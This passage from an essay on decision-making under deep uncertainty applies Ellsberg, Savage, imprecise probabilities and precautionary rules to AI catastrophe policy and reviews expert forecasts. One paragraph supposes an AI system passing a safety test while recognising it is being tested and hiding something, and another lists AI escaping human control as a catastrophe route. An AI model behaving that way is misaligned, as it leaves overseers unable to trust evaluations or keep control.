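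Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which color they bet on within either urn. But for both red and black, they preferred to bet on urn II rather than urn I. No set of probabilities fits these choices. They imply that red and black are each less likely to be drawn from urn I than from urn II, but the probabilities of the two colors must add up to 1 in each urn.

Another version of the experiment uses one urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

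| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often preferred bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do bets III and IV, so by the sure-thing principle the payoffs for yellow should not affect either choice. Apart from those payoffs, bet III is the same as bet I and bet IV is the same as bet II, so a person who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. Choosing I over II implies that the person considers red more likely than black, but choosing IV over III implies the opposite.

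Ellsberg gathered these answers by informal questioning, but he cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman that gave similar results. Some of the people he asked, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them and felt guilty about it. Savage also violated them, and after thinking it over he wanted to stand by his choices. Many people still preferred urn II when it contained only 49 balls of their color, so they would accept a slightly lower chance of winning to know what the chance was.

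Knight wrote that someone who does not know an urn's contents would have to bet as if the colors were equally likely. Ellsberg noticed that most people do not bet this way, and that if Knight had been right, his distinction between risk and uncertainty would have made little difference to how people act.

Raiffa thought that people who violate the axioms need more practice applying them, and there is an argument to support him. Suppose a player drawing from urn I tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on. If the urn contains 80 red balls, her probability of winning is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, and it is the same for any other mixture. Urn I then gives her the same chance of winning as urn II, so her reluctance to use it looks like a mistake. This argument works only because she can bet on either color, whereas a society worried about AI catastrophe can't toss a coin to decide whether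 the catastrophe would leave it better or worse off.

The urns show that sensible people can knowingly decline to act on a single probability, but not that they use maximin. Each of the four bets has a best outcome of $100 and a worst outcome of $0, so someone using maximin would be indifferent among them. Ellsberg thought that choosing by the worst case alone would ignore the probability judgments that evidence does support, and that complete ignorance hardly ever occurs. He attributed people's choices to what he called ambiguity, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of their information. He suggested that when ambiguity is high, a cautious person gives some weight to her best estimate and some to the worst estimate she considers reasonable. AI involves two things he associated with ambiguity, the results of research and development and widely differing expectations.

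### Consistency and evidence

Suppose someone is about to attend a lecture entitled "Cydophines and Abordites" and has no idea what either word means. Cydophines might be enzymes, or grammatical structures in an ancient language. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that it would be irrational to choose a number for the probability that all cydophines are abordites and insist that it was the answer, even though no choice would be inconsistent.

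Gilboa and colleagues compare Savage's axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally. A person can satisfy that principle by being equally cruel to everyone, so it cannot be all there is to morality. A person who stays certain that smoking is harmless, whatever doctors discover, can likewise satisfy all the axioms. Rational beliefs must also be justified by evidence. When there isn't enough evidence to support any particular probability, the demands for consistency and justification conflict, and they think it is sometimes more rational to give up some consistency.

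Gilboa and colleagues give an example that resembles the problem of AI. A government suspects another country of building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree about whether the country will have them within a year. Suppose war would be the best choice at a probability of 90% but not at 20%. It would be hard to defend starting a war because of a 90% estimate that someone chose to satisfy Savage's axioms. The government could keep the peace by default, or it could prepare for the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither policy is perfectly rational, since the first favors the status quo only because it is the status quo, and the second violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational.

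A Bayesian will say that these alternatives only hide the arbitrary number. If war would be justified above a probability of 60%, a government that keeps the peace acts as though the probability were lower, and it might do better to say so and let others check its reasoning. This seems right up to a point, because stating an estimate invites criticism in a way that appealing to a default does not. But people can scrutinize an estimate without agreeing that a decision should rest on it.

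Refusing to assign a probability is also easier to justify for cydophines than for AI. The person waiting for the lecture knows nothing about the subject, whereas people know a good deal about how engineers train AI systems and how those systems behave, even if this knowledge does not establish a probability of catastrophe. The example supports refusing to assign numbers when there is almost no evidence, but it does not show how much evidence is enough to assign them.

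Savage's theory is also more demanding for large policy decisions than for draws from an urn. Suppose a government can allow a new kind of AI system or ban it, and each policy either leads to catastrophe or does not. A complete description of the situation must specify what would happen under both policies, which gives four possible states of the world. Catastrophe or safety can be assigned to those four states in 16 ways, and the theory requires the government to have preferences over all 16. Only two are real options, and one of the other 14 is an imaginary policy that causes a catastrophe exactly when one real policy would and the other would not. The government will also never learn which state it was in, because it will see the results of only one policy. Gilboa and colleagues make this objection about wars and bank rescues, and they find the axioms much less compelling when theorists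 have to construct the states of the world in this way. Savage intended his theory for what he called small worlds, in which people can survey all the relevant possibilities in advance, and he thought that even planning a picnic was too complicated to qualify.

### Equal weights and probabilities of probabilities

Bayesians have methods for assigning a probability when evidence is scarce. The oldest is the principle of insufficient reason, which gives each possibility equal weight. Ellsberg observed that people who kept to the axioms tended to fall back on this principle when in doubt.

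As the example of the nine kinds of survival showed, the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities, and a decision can too. Suppose an AI catastrophe can occur only if developers build highly advanced AI, the AI escapes human control, and the escape is catastrophic. Someone with no further information could apply the principle in at least three ways.

| Where the equal weights go | Probability of catastrophe |
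|---|---|
| Two outcomes: catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% |
| Four outcomes: no advanced AI, AI under control, harmless escape, catastrophic escape | 25% |
| Three successive yes-or-no questions: is it built, does it escape, is the escape catastrophic | 12.5% |

A precaution that is worthwhile only if the probability exceeds 20% is justified under the first two methods but not the third, although the person's knowledge is the same in all three. If she prefers one method because she knows something about how the events depend on one another, she is relying on knowledge, and the principle was supposed to work without any.

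Symmetry can still limit a probability. De Finetti described a die that is slightly too long, with two square faces and four oblong ones. It is natural to assume that the oblong faces are equally likely, that the square faces are equally likely, and that each oblong face is likelier than each square one. The probability of a given oblong face must then lie between 1/6 and 1/4. These assumptions don't determine where in that range it lies, and de Finetti expected different people to choose different values. He added that it would not be irrational to interpret this, as Keynes did, to mean that some probabilities are not comparable.

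Another method is to assign probabilities to probabilities. A forecaster who can't decide whether the probability of catastrophe is 1%, 10% or 40% might give these answers weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Her overall probability is then 0.5% + 3% + 8%, or 11.5%. A Bayesian concludes that she can be unsure of a probability and still have one. Sunstein mentions this technique as one reason to think that regulators seldom face pure uncertainty, and adds that regulators who can't assign the weights might assign probabilities to the possible weights as well.

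The calculation is correct, but the weights need support too. Equal weights would have given 17%. If the forecaster has no more evidence for 50%, 30% and 20% than she had for a single figure, averaging has not made her answer any more secure. Averaging again over different possible weights only raises the same question about a new set of weights. Ellsberg allowed, for the sake of argument, that a person can always combine her judgments into one estimate in this way. She can still ask how far to trust the estimate. Her answer adds no evidence about the event, because the estimate already includes all the evidence she has. Savage noted in his book that people feel relatively sure of some probabilities and unsure of others, and he complained that neither his theory nor any other device he knew of could make this notion less vague.

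Bayesians can still take into account how insecure an estimate is. New evidence will probably change a shaky estimate of 10% more than a well-supported one, so someone with the shaky estimate has more reason to pay for research or postpone an irreversible decision. Once she has to choose and can learn nothing more, however, Savage's theory treats the two estimates alike.

### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

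The economist John Harsanyi used the Bayesian view to argue against maximin. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. She would have to fly to take the Chicago job, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should take the dull one. Harsanyi thought it was irrational to let such an unlikely event control the decision, and he argued that following maximin amounts to treating the worst outcome as nearly certain.

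The story does not refute a narrowed principle, because airline accident rates are well known and a principle that applies only when probabilities are missing would exclude the case. Harsanyi's more general claim, that a person who follows maximin acts as if she were nearly certain of the worst, is right only for some stakes. Suppose that allowing a technology gains 1 if all goes well and loses L in a catastrophe, while banning it yields 0. By expected value, a ban is better when the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + L). If L is 0.1, this threshold is 91%, so a person who bans the technology does act as Harsanyi says. If L is 99, the threshold is only 1%. When the loss is as great as extinction, she acts like a Bayesian with a rather low estimate of the danger. Harsanyi's objection is therefore weakest in the cases for which Gardiner designed the principle, where the gains matter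 little and the worst outcome is unacceptable.

### From having a number to acting on it

Even if a Bayesian could overcome these difficulties and derive a probability of AI catastrophe from any rational person's choices, she would still have to show that people should act on it. Elster, who gave the example of Norway in the year 3000, denied that people should act on a probability just because it can be derived this way.

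Sunstein illustrates the gap with his two Labrador retrievers. An observer could calculate subjective probabilities from how the dogs respond to cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but nobody would conclude that the dogs never face uncertainty, or rely on those probabilities to judge traffic. The comparison is a little unfair to human forecasters, who can examine evidence, explain their reasons and track the accuracy of their past predictions. Those abilities would make a forecaster's number worth using, but Savage's theorem doesn't require any of them.

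Using probabilities derived from choices to make a choice is also somewhat circular. Friedman says that an observer may treat people as if they assigned probabilities, which describes what they do. A government that has not yet decided what to do about AI has made no decision for an observer to interpret. The Bayesian answer is to begin with simpler choices, such as the forecaster's choice between the disaster and the wheel, and use the resulting number in the difficult one. This is sensible for someone with firm preferences about the simple bets, but a person who is unsure about the danger from AI will probably be unsure about those bets as well.

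### What the reply defeats

The reply refutes the claim that nobody can state a probability of AI catastrophe. But it doesn't rule out three of the four more serious meanings of "unassignable", and its founders accepted much of what those three imply. De Finetti agreed that no number has an objective basis, because he thought no probability has one. He also held that two people with the same information can coherently assign different probabilities, which is close to saying that the evidence fits more than one number.

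The reply does not answer the claim that the parties cannot agree, because Savage's axioms apply to one person at a time. In a 1967 insurance textbook, de Finetti suggested that Knight's "risks" are the cases in which different people's valuations are nearly the same. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* infers that cases in which valuations differ considerably could count as uncertainty even for a subjectivist. De Finetti and Savage also allowed that a range of probabilities may suit a group making a collective decision, and decisions about AI policy are usually collective.

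The reply does challenge the claim that the numbers are too insecure to act on, the claim that matters for Gardiner's principle. If rationality required everyone to obey Savage's axioms in every decision, a person would have to use her best estimate however weak the evidence for it, and Gardiner's condition would never justify ignoring a probability. But the threat of a sure loss does not establish that requirement, and Savage violated his own axioms when Ellsberg questioned him about the urns. Whether an estimate of AI catastrophe is too insecure to use therefore depends on the evidence behind it.

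## When the probability is a range

Someone who can't defend any single probability of AI catastrophe may still be confident that some numbers are too low and others too high. Philosophers and statisticians represent such beliefs with imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that this means using a set of probability functions instead of just one. Each function assigns an exact probability to every event under consideration, following the laws of probability. An event's lower probability is the lowest number that any function in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest.

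We can think of the set as a committee whose members each have exact probabilities and update them on new evidence as a Bayesian would. The person whose beliefs they represent accepts only what all of them accept. If the members' probabilities of an AI catastrophe run from 1% to 30%, she thinks a catastrophe is at least as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100, but she has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six.

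The set contains more information than the range. Suppose every member thinks that safety testing would halve the probability of catastrophe. With testing, the range runs from 0.5% to 15%, which overlaps with the original 1% to 30%. Someone who knew only the two ranges couldn't tell that every member thinks testing helps.

A range can also come from exact probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to developers building highly advanced AI by 2060 and a 40% probability to governments failing to agree on any controls by then, but doesn't know how the two are related. The probability of both is at most 40%, and it is at least 10% because the two probabilities add up to 110%, which is 10 points more than the total possible without overlap. It is 28%, the product of the two, only if the events are independent.

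### The case for imprecise beliefs

The philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise beliefs by distinguishing the weight of evidence from its balance. If someone has watched a coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, she has a lot of evidence, and it is evenly balanced. If she knows nothing about a second coin's bias, her evidence is also balanced, but only because she has none. A Bayesian gives heads a probability of one half in both cases. Someone who uses imprecise probabilities can give heads one half for the first coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the second.

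The philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The probability that the next object will be toothpaste is hard to judge. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and there is no symmetry to reason from. Greater intelligence and better computers wouldn't help, because the problem lies in the evidence. Isaac Levi, an early defender of imprecise probabilities, thought that an exact judgment in such cases would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

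Levi distinguished people whose degree of belief is a range from people who have an exact degree of belief but can't discover it by introspection. The difference matters for the uncertainty condition because better questioning could produce a usable number from forecasters who have an exact belief but hesitate between 5% and 10%. If the evidence supports no exact number, questioning them further would only make them pick one.

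However, the width of a range does not measure how much evidence someone has. If one witness says a coin favors heads and an equally reliable witness says it favors tails, a person who takes both seriously will have a wide range despite having a fair amount of evidence. A wide range for AI catastrophe could come from scarce evidence or from conflicting evidence.

### Elga's bets and White's coin

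Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities, even though his toothpaste example suggests otherwise. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other. She knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between. Suppose her probability for H is a range from 10% to 80%.

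| | H is true | H is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it is foolish to reject both. A person with an exact probability will always take at least one, because bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But if her probability is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet might be good or bad. Most rules for imprecise probabilities allow her to decline A and then decline B, which leaves her with nothing instead of $5.

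Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could act as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range, but then she would have to value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If her evidence can't justify an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could justify an exact price. Alternatively, declining bet A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she would then accept bet B. Elga objects that by the same reasoning, deciding to wear a raincoat should make someone more confident that it will rain. Finally, she could decline A while planning to accept B. Elga replies that B offers the same money whether or not she was offered A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. Some theorists disagree, and point out that people who keep to their plans do better in situations like this one.

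Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule may permit someone to refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, instead points to a type of rule for imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both. Elga conceded the point in an erratum, although Bradley and Steele find that the rule has odd consequences in other decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would prove that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong.

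The bets do show that a government that judges its AI policies one at a time, each by its worst case, could reject two policies that would together leave it better off whatever happens. It can avoid this by judging them together, which doesn't require an exact probability. Elga also allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different exact probabilities. So even if he is right that rational people must have exact probabilities, the evidence about AI could still fit more than one number.

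Roger White's objection concerns learning. Suppose a person has no idea whether a certain claim is true, so her probability for it runs from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so she can't tell which side is which, then tosses the coin. It lands with the claim facing up. Her probability of heads was one half before the toss, but she now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so her probability of heads must also run from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up, so she knew before the toss that either result would make her belief about heads less exact. Philosophers call this effect dilation. White thinks that if she knows she will soon have a vague belief, she should have it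 already.

The committee makes this less strange. A member who is 90% sure of the claim now thinks heads 90% likely, while one who is 20% sure thinks it 20% likely. Each draws the right conclusion from the toss, but they no longer agree about heads. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that this is not enough to defend Joyce's view. According to the Reflection Principle, people's present probabilities should match what they expect their later ones to be. Topey thinks Joyce's supporters must either give a compelling reason to reject this principle or admit that the rational probabilities in White's case are exact. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two other responses, changing how people update their sets of probabilities and ruling out the sets that dilate.

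A regulator could face something similar if an AI system passes a safety test but nobody knows whether it recognized that it was being tested. The result will reassure people who think it did not, while those who think it did may suspect the system of hiding something. The test could thus widen the range of reasonable probabilities. Sunstein's argument for waiting when a harm is irreversible assumes that better information may arrive, but more information does not always narrow the range.

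### Two rules for choosing with a range

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a cautious rule, called maxmin expected utility, for choosing with a set of probabilities. Utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for the chooser. Someone who follows the rule calculates each option's expected utility under every probability function in the set and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. The rule would explain why people prefer the urn with known contents in Ellsberg's experiment.

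Stewart (2024) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the rule has maximin and expected utility maximization as special cases. If the set contains every probability function, some of them make the worst outcome certain, so the rule gives the same answers as maximin. If the set contains only one function, the rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber wanted a rule that gives some weight to hopes as well as fears. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes an "α-precautionary principle", under which the value of an option is

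α × (its value in the worst case) + (1 − α) × (its value in the best case).

The weight α is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how pessimistic the decision maker is, and an α of 1 gives maxmin. Officials have to decide which best case and worst case are plausible enough to consider, and how to balance them. Farber likes that politicians and the public can understand these questions, whereas such value judgments tend to be hard to see in technical models.

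Farber applies the rule to climate change with an optimistic α of 0.01. His worst case is the end of civilization, a loss of $1,000 trillion, and his best case is a $1 trillion benefit from warming. The weighted loss is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion, so even an optimist should be willing to spend a great deal on prevention. The worst-case estimate he cites is ten times larger than the figure he uses, and would raise the result to about $99 trillion. For nanotechnology, he thinks the possible benefits are too great to justify holding back research and development, and he recommends safety studies and limits on public exposure.

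Farber intends the rule for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, but a weight of 1% on the end of civilization enters the calculation exactly as a probability of 1% would. He can reply that the weight expresses an attitude, not a belief about what will happen. Officials would still have to defend choosing 1% over 0.1%, and a weight of 0.1% would reduce the $9 trillion loss to roughly zero.

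### A worked example

Suppose a government can let developers proceed with a new kind of AI system or restrict it. Proceeding yields +10 without a catastrophe and −500 with one, while restricting yields 0 either way. These payoffs are imaginary, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of proceeding is 10(1 − p) − 500p, or 10 − 510p. So the break-even probability, at which both options have the same expected value, is 10/510, or about 1.96%.

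The table gives the results for three ranges. The limits of the middle one, 0.12% and 20%, come from surveys of forecasters and experts.

| Range for the probability of catastrophe | Expected value of proceeding at the lower limit | Expected value of proceeding at the upper limit | Choice under maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | +9.9 | +4.9 | Proceed |
| 0.12% to 20% | +9.4 | −92 | Restrict |
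| 3% to 30% | −5.3 | −143 | Restrict |

Only the middle range requires a special rule. If the whole range is below 1.96%, proceeding is better at every probability in it, and if the whole range is above 1.96%, restricting is better. In both cases, a government can decide by ordinary expected value without knowing where in the range the probability lies. In the middle range, proceeding is better at the low end and restricting is better at the high end, so the choice depends on how cautious the government is. Under maxmin expected utility, the government compares the lowest expected value of each option and restricts, because the lowest is −92 for proceeding and 0 for restricting.

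Under the weighted rule, a government facing the middle range restricts if it gives the worst case more than about 9% of the weight, since 0.093 × (−92) + 0.907 × 9.4 is roughly 0. Using that threshold weight is the same as acting on a probability of 1.96%. In general, applying the weighted rule to this choice means acting on a single probability between the two limits, determined by α. With equal weights, that probability is about 10%. Elga's complaint about the midpoint therefore applies here too.

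The weighted rule still differs from using one exact probability, because the worst-case probability depends on the option. If α is 0.75, someone offered Elga's bets treats H as 62.5% likely when considering bet A and 27.5% likely when considering bet B, and so declines both.

The conclusions also depend heavily on the payoffs. If the loss were 50,000 instead of 500, the break-even probability would be about 0.02%, and the whole range from 0.12% to 20% would favor restricting. If the loss were 30, the break-even probability would be 25%, and the whole range would favor proceeding. So people who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about whether the uncertainty affects the decision.

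### Whether a precautionary rule can be consistent

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable principles of choice. Critics replied that his proofs assumed people can compare all likelihoods and all values, while the principle is meant for cases where they can't. Stewart proves more general results without these assumptions.

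One result concerns a rule that makes an option unacceptable if it has a higher chance of catastrophe, and makes both options acceptable if their chances are equal. Suppose one AI project has a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance of killing everyone, while another has a 1% chance of killing a tenth and a 4% chance of killing everyone. Both have a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the rule permits either. But the only difference between them is that the second is more likely to kill everyone, which is a good reason to reject it. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution can avoid this problem by dropping the part of the rule about equal chances.

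His other result is harder to avoid. It concerns a weaker rule, which forbids an option only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a comparably bad catastrophe, and only if neither chance is negligible. This rule is inconsistent with the claim that in even one such pair of options, the more dangerous one is acceptable, perhaps because of its benefits. The proof is short, since the rule forbids exactly what the claim allows. The result matters because the claim assumes so little. Anyone who accepts the rule has to hold that no benefit could ever justify a noticeably greater chance of catastrophe.

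Appealing to deep uncertainty or to values that people can't compare therefore does not protect such a rule. The objection applies less clearly to Gardiner's principle, which covers only choices where society cares little for the gains it gives up. That excludes choices where large gains make up for extra danger. But the more often decisions about AI involve such gains, the less often Gardiner's principle will apply to them.

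Stewart also describes a two-step procedure that combines weighing benefits with caution. The chooser first eliminates every option that isn't best under at least one probability function in the set, then applies maxmin expected utility to the rest. In the worked example with the middle range, proceeding is best at 0.12% and restricting is best at 20%, so the first step eliminates neither, and the chooser restricts. The first step matters more when there are at least three options. Suppose someone may take at most one of Elga's bets. Under maxmin alone she takes neither, because each bet's lowest expected value is negative. The first step eliminates the option of taking neither, because at any probability at least one bet has a positive expected value. She then takes bet A, whose lowest expected value is −$5, compared with −$7.50 for bet B. Other writers have proposed the opposite order,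 avoiding catastrophe first and then maximizing expected utility.

Even when the probability is exact, a decision can be difficult if people can't compare the values at stake. Stewart raises the question of whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives. Suppose reasonable people could value the catastrophe in the worked example anywhere from −100 to −10,000. The break-even probability then ranges from about 9% to 0.1%. If everyone agreed that the probability of catastrophe was exactly 2%, the expected value of proceeding would be +7.8 if the catastrophe is valued at −100, and about −190 if it is valued at −10,000. The government would still be undecided, but the uncertainty condition would not hold because the probabilities are known.

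### How wide the range must be

If any range, however narrow, counted as a missing probability, the uncertainty condition would be met in almost every case, because regulators rarely know exact probabilities.

At the other extreme, the condition might be met only when the probability could lie anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Sunstein's remark that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" is an objection to principles that require this. Even for a catastrophic pandemic, he thinks regulators might be able to narrow the range to 2% to 30%. If so, Gardiner's argument applies only in exotic cases, though Sunstein adds that "we are living with some of them".

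Requiring a range of 0 to 1 also has a technical problem, which is that standard updating can never narrow it. A committee member whose probability is 0 or 1 keeps it whatever the evidence. Removing those members doesn't help, because others have probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. Regulators who began in Beyleveld and Brownsword's extreme uncertainty, which excludes only 0 and 1 themselves, would therefore stay there however much they learned about AI. With a range of 1% to 99%, by contrast, five independent findings that were each four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't would raise the lower limit from 1% to 91%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that a range of 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief.

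Finally, a probability could count as missing when its range includes numbers on both sides of the break-even probability. This fits Gardiner's condition best, because he asks whether knowledge of the likelihoods is too insecure, and an estimate's insecurity matters if reasonable changes to the estimate would reverse the decision. It also fits Rawls's view that how secure an estimate must be depends on what people are deciding. Sunstein reasons similarly about regulations with uncertain benefits. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if nobody can assign probabilities within that range.

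On this interpretation, the rarity of pure uncertainty is no longer a serious objection, since a range can include the break-even probability without being nearly as wide as 0 to 1. Sunstein also worries that maximin would force regulators to eliminate a terrible harm even if they knew its probability was between 0.02% and 0.05%. Maximin does require this, but maxmin expected utility doesn't. In the worked example, proceeding has an expected value of at least +9.7 throughout that range, so the government proceeds.

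A range can't quite meet the uncertainty condition just by including the break-even probability, though. A range of 1.9% to 2.1% includes 1.96%, but the expected value of proceeding is between +0.3 and −0.7, so the government loses little by choosing wrongly. With a range of 0.12% to 20%, it could give up an expected 9.4 by restricting or incur an expected loss of 92 by proceeding. The condition is therefore a matter of degree and depends on both the evidence and the size of the possible mistakes.

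In the example, a government using maxmin expected utility needs to know only whether the upper limit is above 1.96%. Raising the lower limit from 0.12% to 1.9% would change nothing, but raising the upper limit from 1% to 3% would reverse the decision. Upper limits are often the hardest part of a range to establish. Farber explains that extreme events may be much more common in systems with strong feedback than a bell curve would predict, and that data seldom include enough of these events to show how much more common they are. Climate scientists can run their models many times and see how often extreme warming occurs in the results. With AI, the upper limit depends mostly on the highest probability an informed person can reasonably hold.

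## What forecasters and experts estimate

Over the past few years, researchers have repeatedly asked AI experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. Typical answers range from about 0.1% to 20%, partly because the surveys define catastrophe differently. In the forecasting surveys, it usually means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years. That is about 800 million deaths at today's population, so a disaster that killed everyone in the United States and Russia would not count.

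### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved highly accurate, mostly on short-range questions.

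The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe from the ninth wave of the institute's survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Without assuming a scenario, the median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The survey also asked for estimates under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks in 2030, and the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10% for the same dates.

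The same panel answered for both scenarios, so the fivefold difference by 2100 comes from the assumed pace of AI progress, not from a split between optimists and pessimists. This difference is large enough to affect policy. In the earlier example with imaginary payoffs, the break-even probability was about 1.96%, so the government would be almost indifferent between restricting the AI system and letting developers proceed at 2%, but would clearly do better to restrict it at 10%.

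In their written explanations, forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before one that large occurred.

Using the conditional figures requires judging how likely rapid progress is, and the panel's expectations have been rising. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave about nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale up to 10. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups' forecasts may still be too low, since *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone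 underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that both had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, superforecasters by more.

The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did, which suggests that the low probabilities of extinction they gave in an earlier study don't reflect a belief that AI is generally safe.

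The institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. This makes the definition harder to apply. If someone used an AI system to help design a virus that killed a billion people, forecasters could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI had caused the deaths.

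In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts from AI models as well. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives four leading models' median forecast of AI catastrophe as 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are between two and three times the experts' medians. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' forecasts are not fully independent of the human estimates, because developers train such models on human writing, which includes earlier forecasts and the arguments for them.

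Some people in the industry give higher numbers. The institute cites a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and describes it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a similar statement by one of the company's researchers, made after a colleague resigned over such concerns. People who are worried have more reason to speak publicly, so these figures are a poor guide to what experts typically think.

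### Surveys of smaller catastrophes

In a study from late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Noetel and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. This seems at first to contradict the LEAP experts, whose median probability for AI catastrophe by 2030 was only 0.3%.

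Most of this gap probably comes from how the studies define catastrophe. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the Delphi study, defines it as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a civilizational scale. Because financial losses alone are enough, this definition is closer to LEAP's smaller harm event than to its AI catastrophe. LEAP's median expert gave the smaller event a 62% probability by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, which is compatible with the Delphi result.

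*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a single danger, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because these probabilities are annual, they can't be compared directly with forecasts for the century. If they stayed constant for 25 years, the probability of at least one such epidemic would be about 7% in the first case and 31% in the second.

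### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at major AI conferences. In October 2023 it emailed 18,459 of them at working addresses, and 2,778 (15%) responded. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

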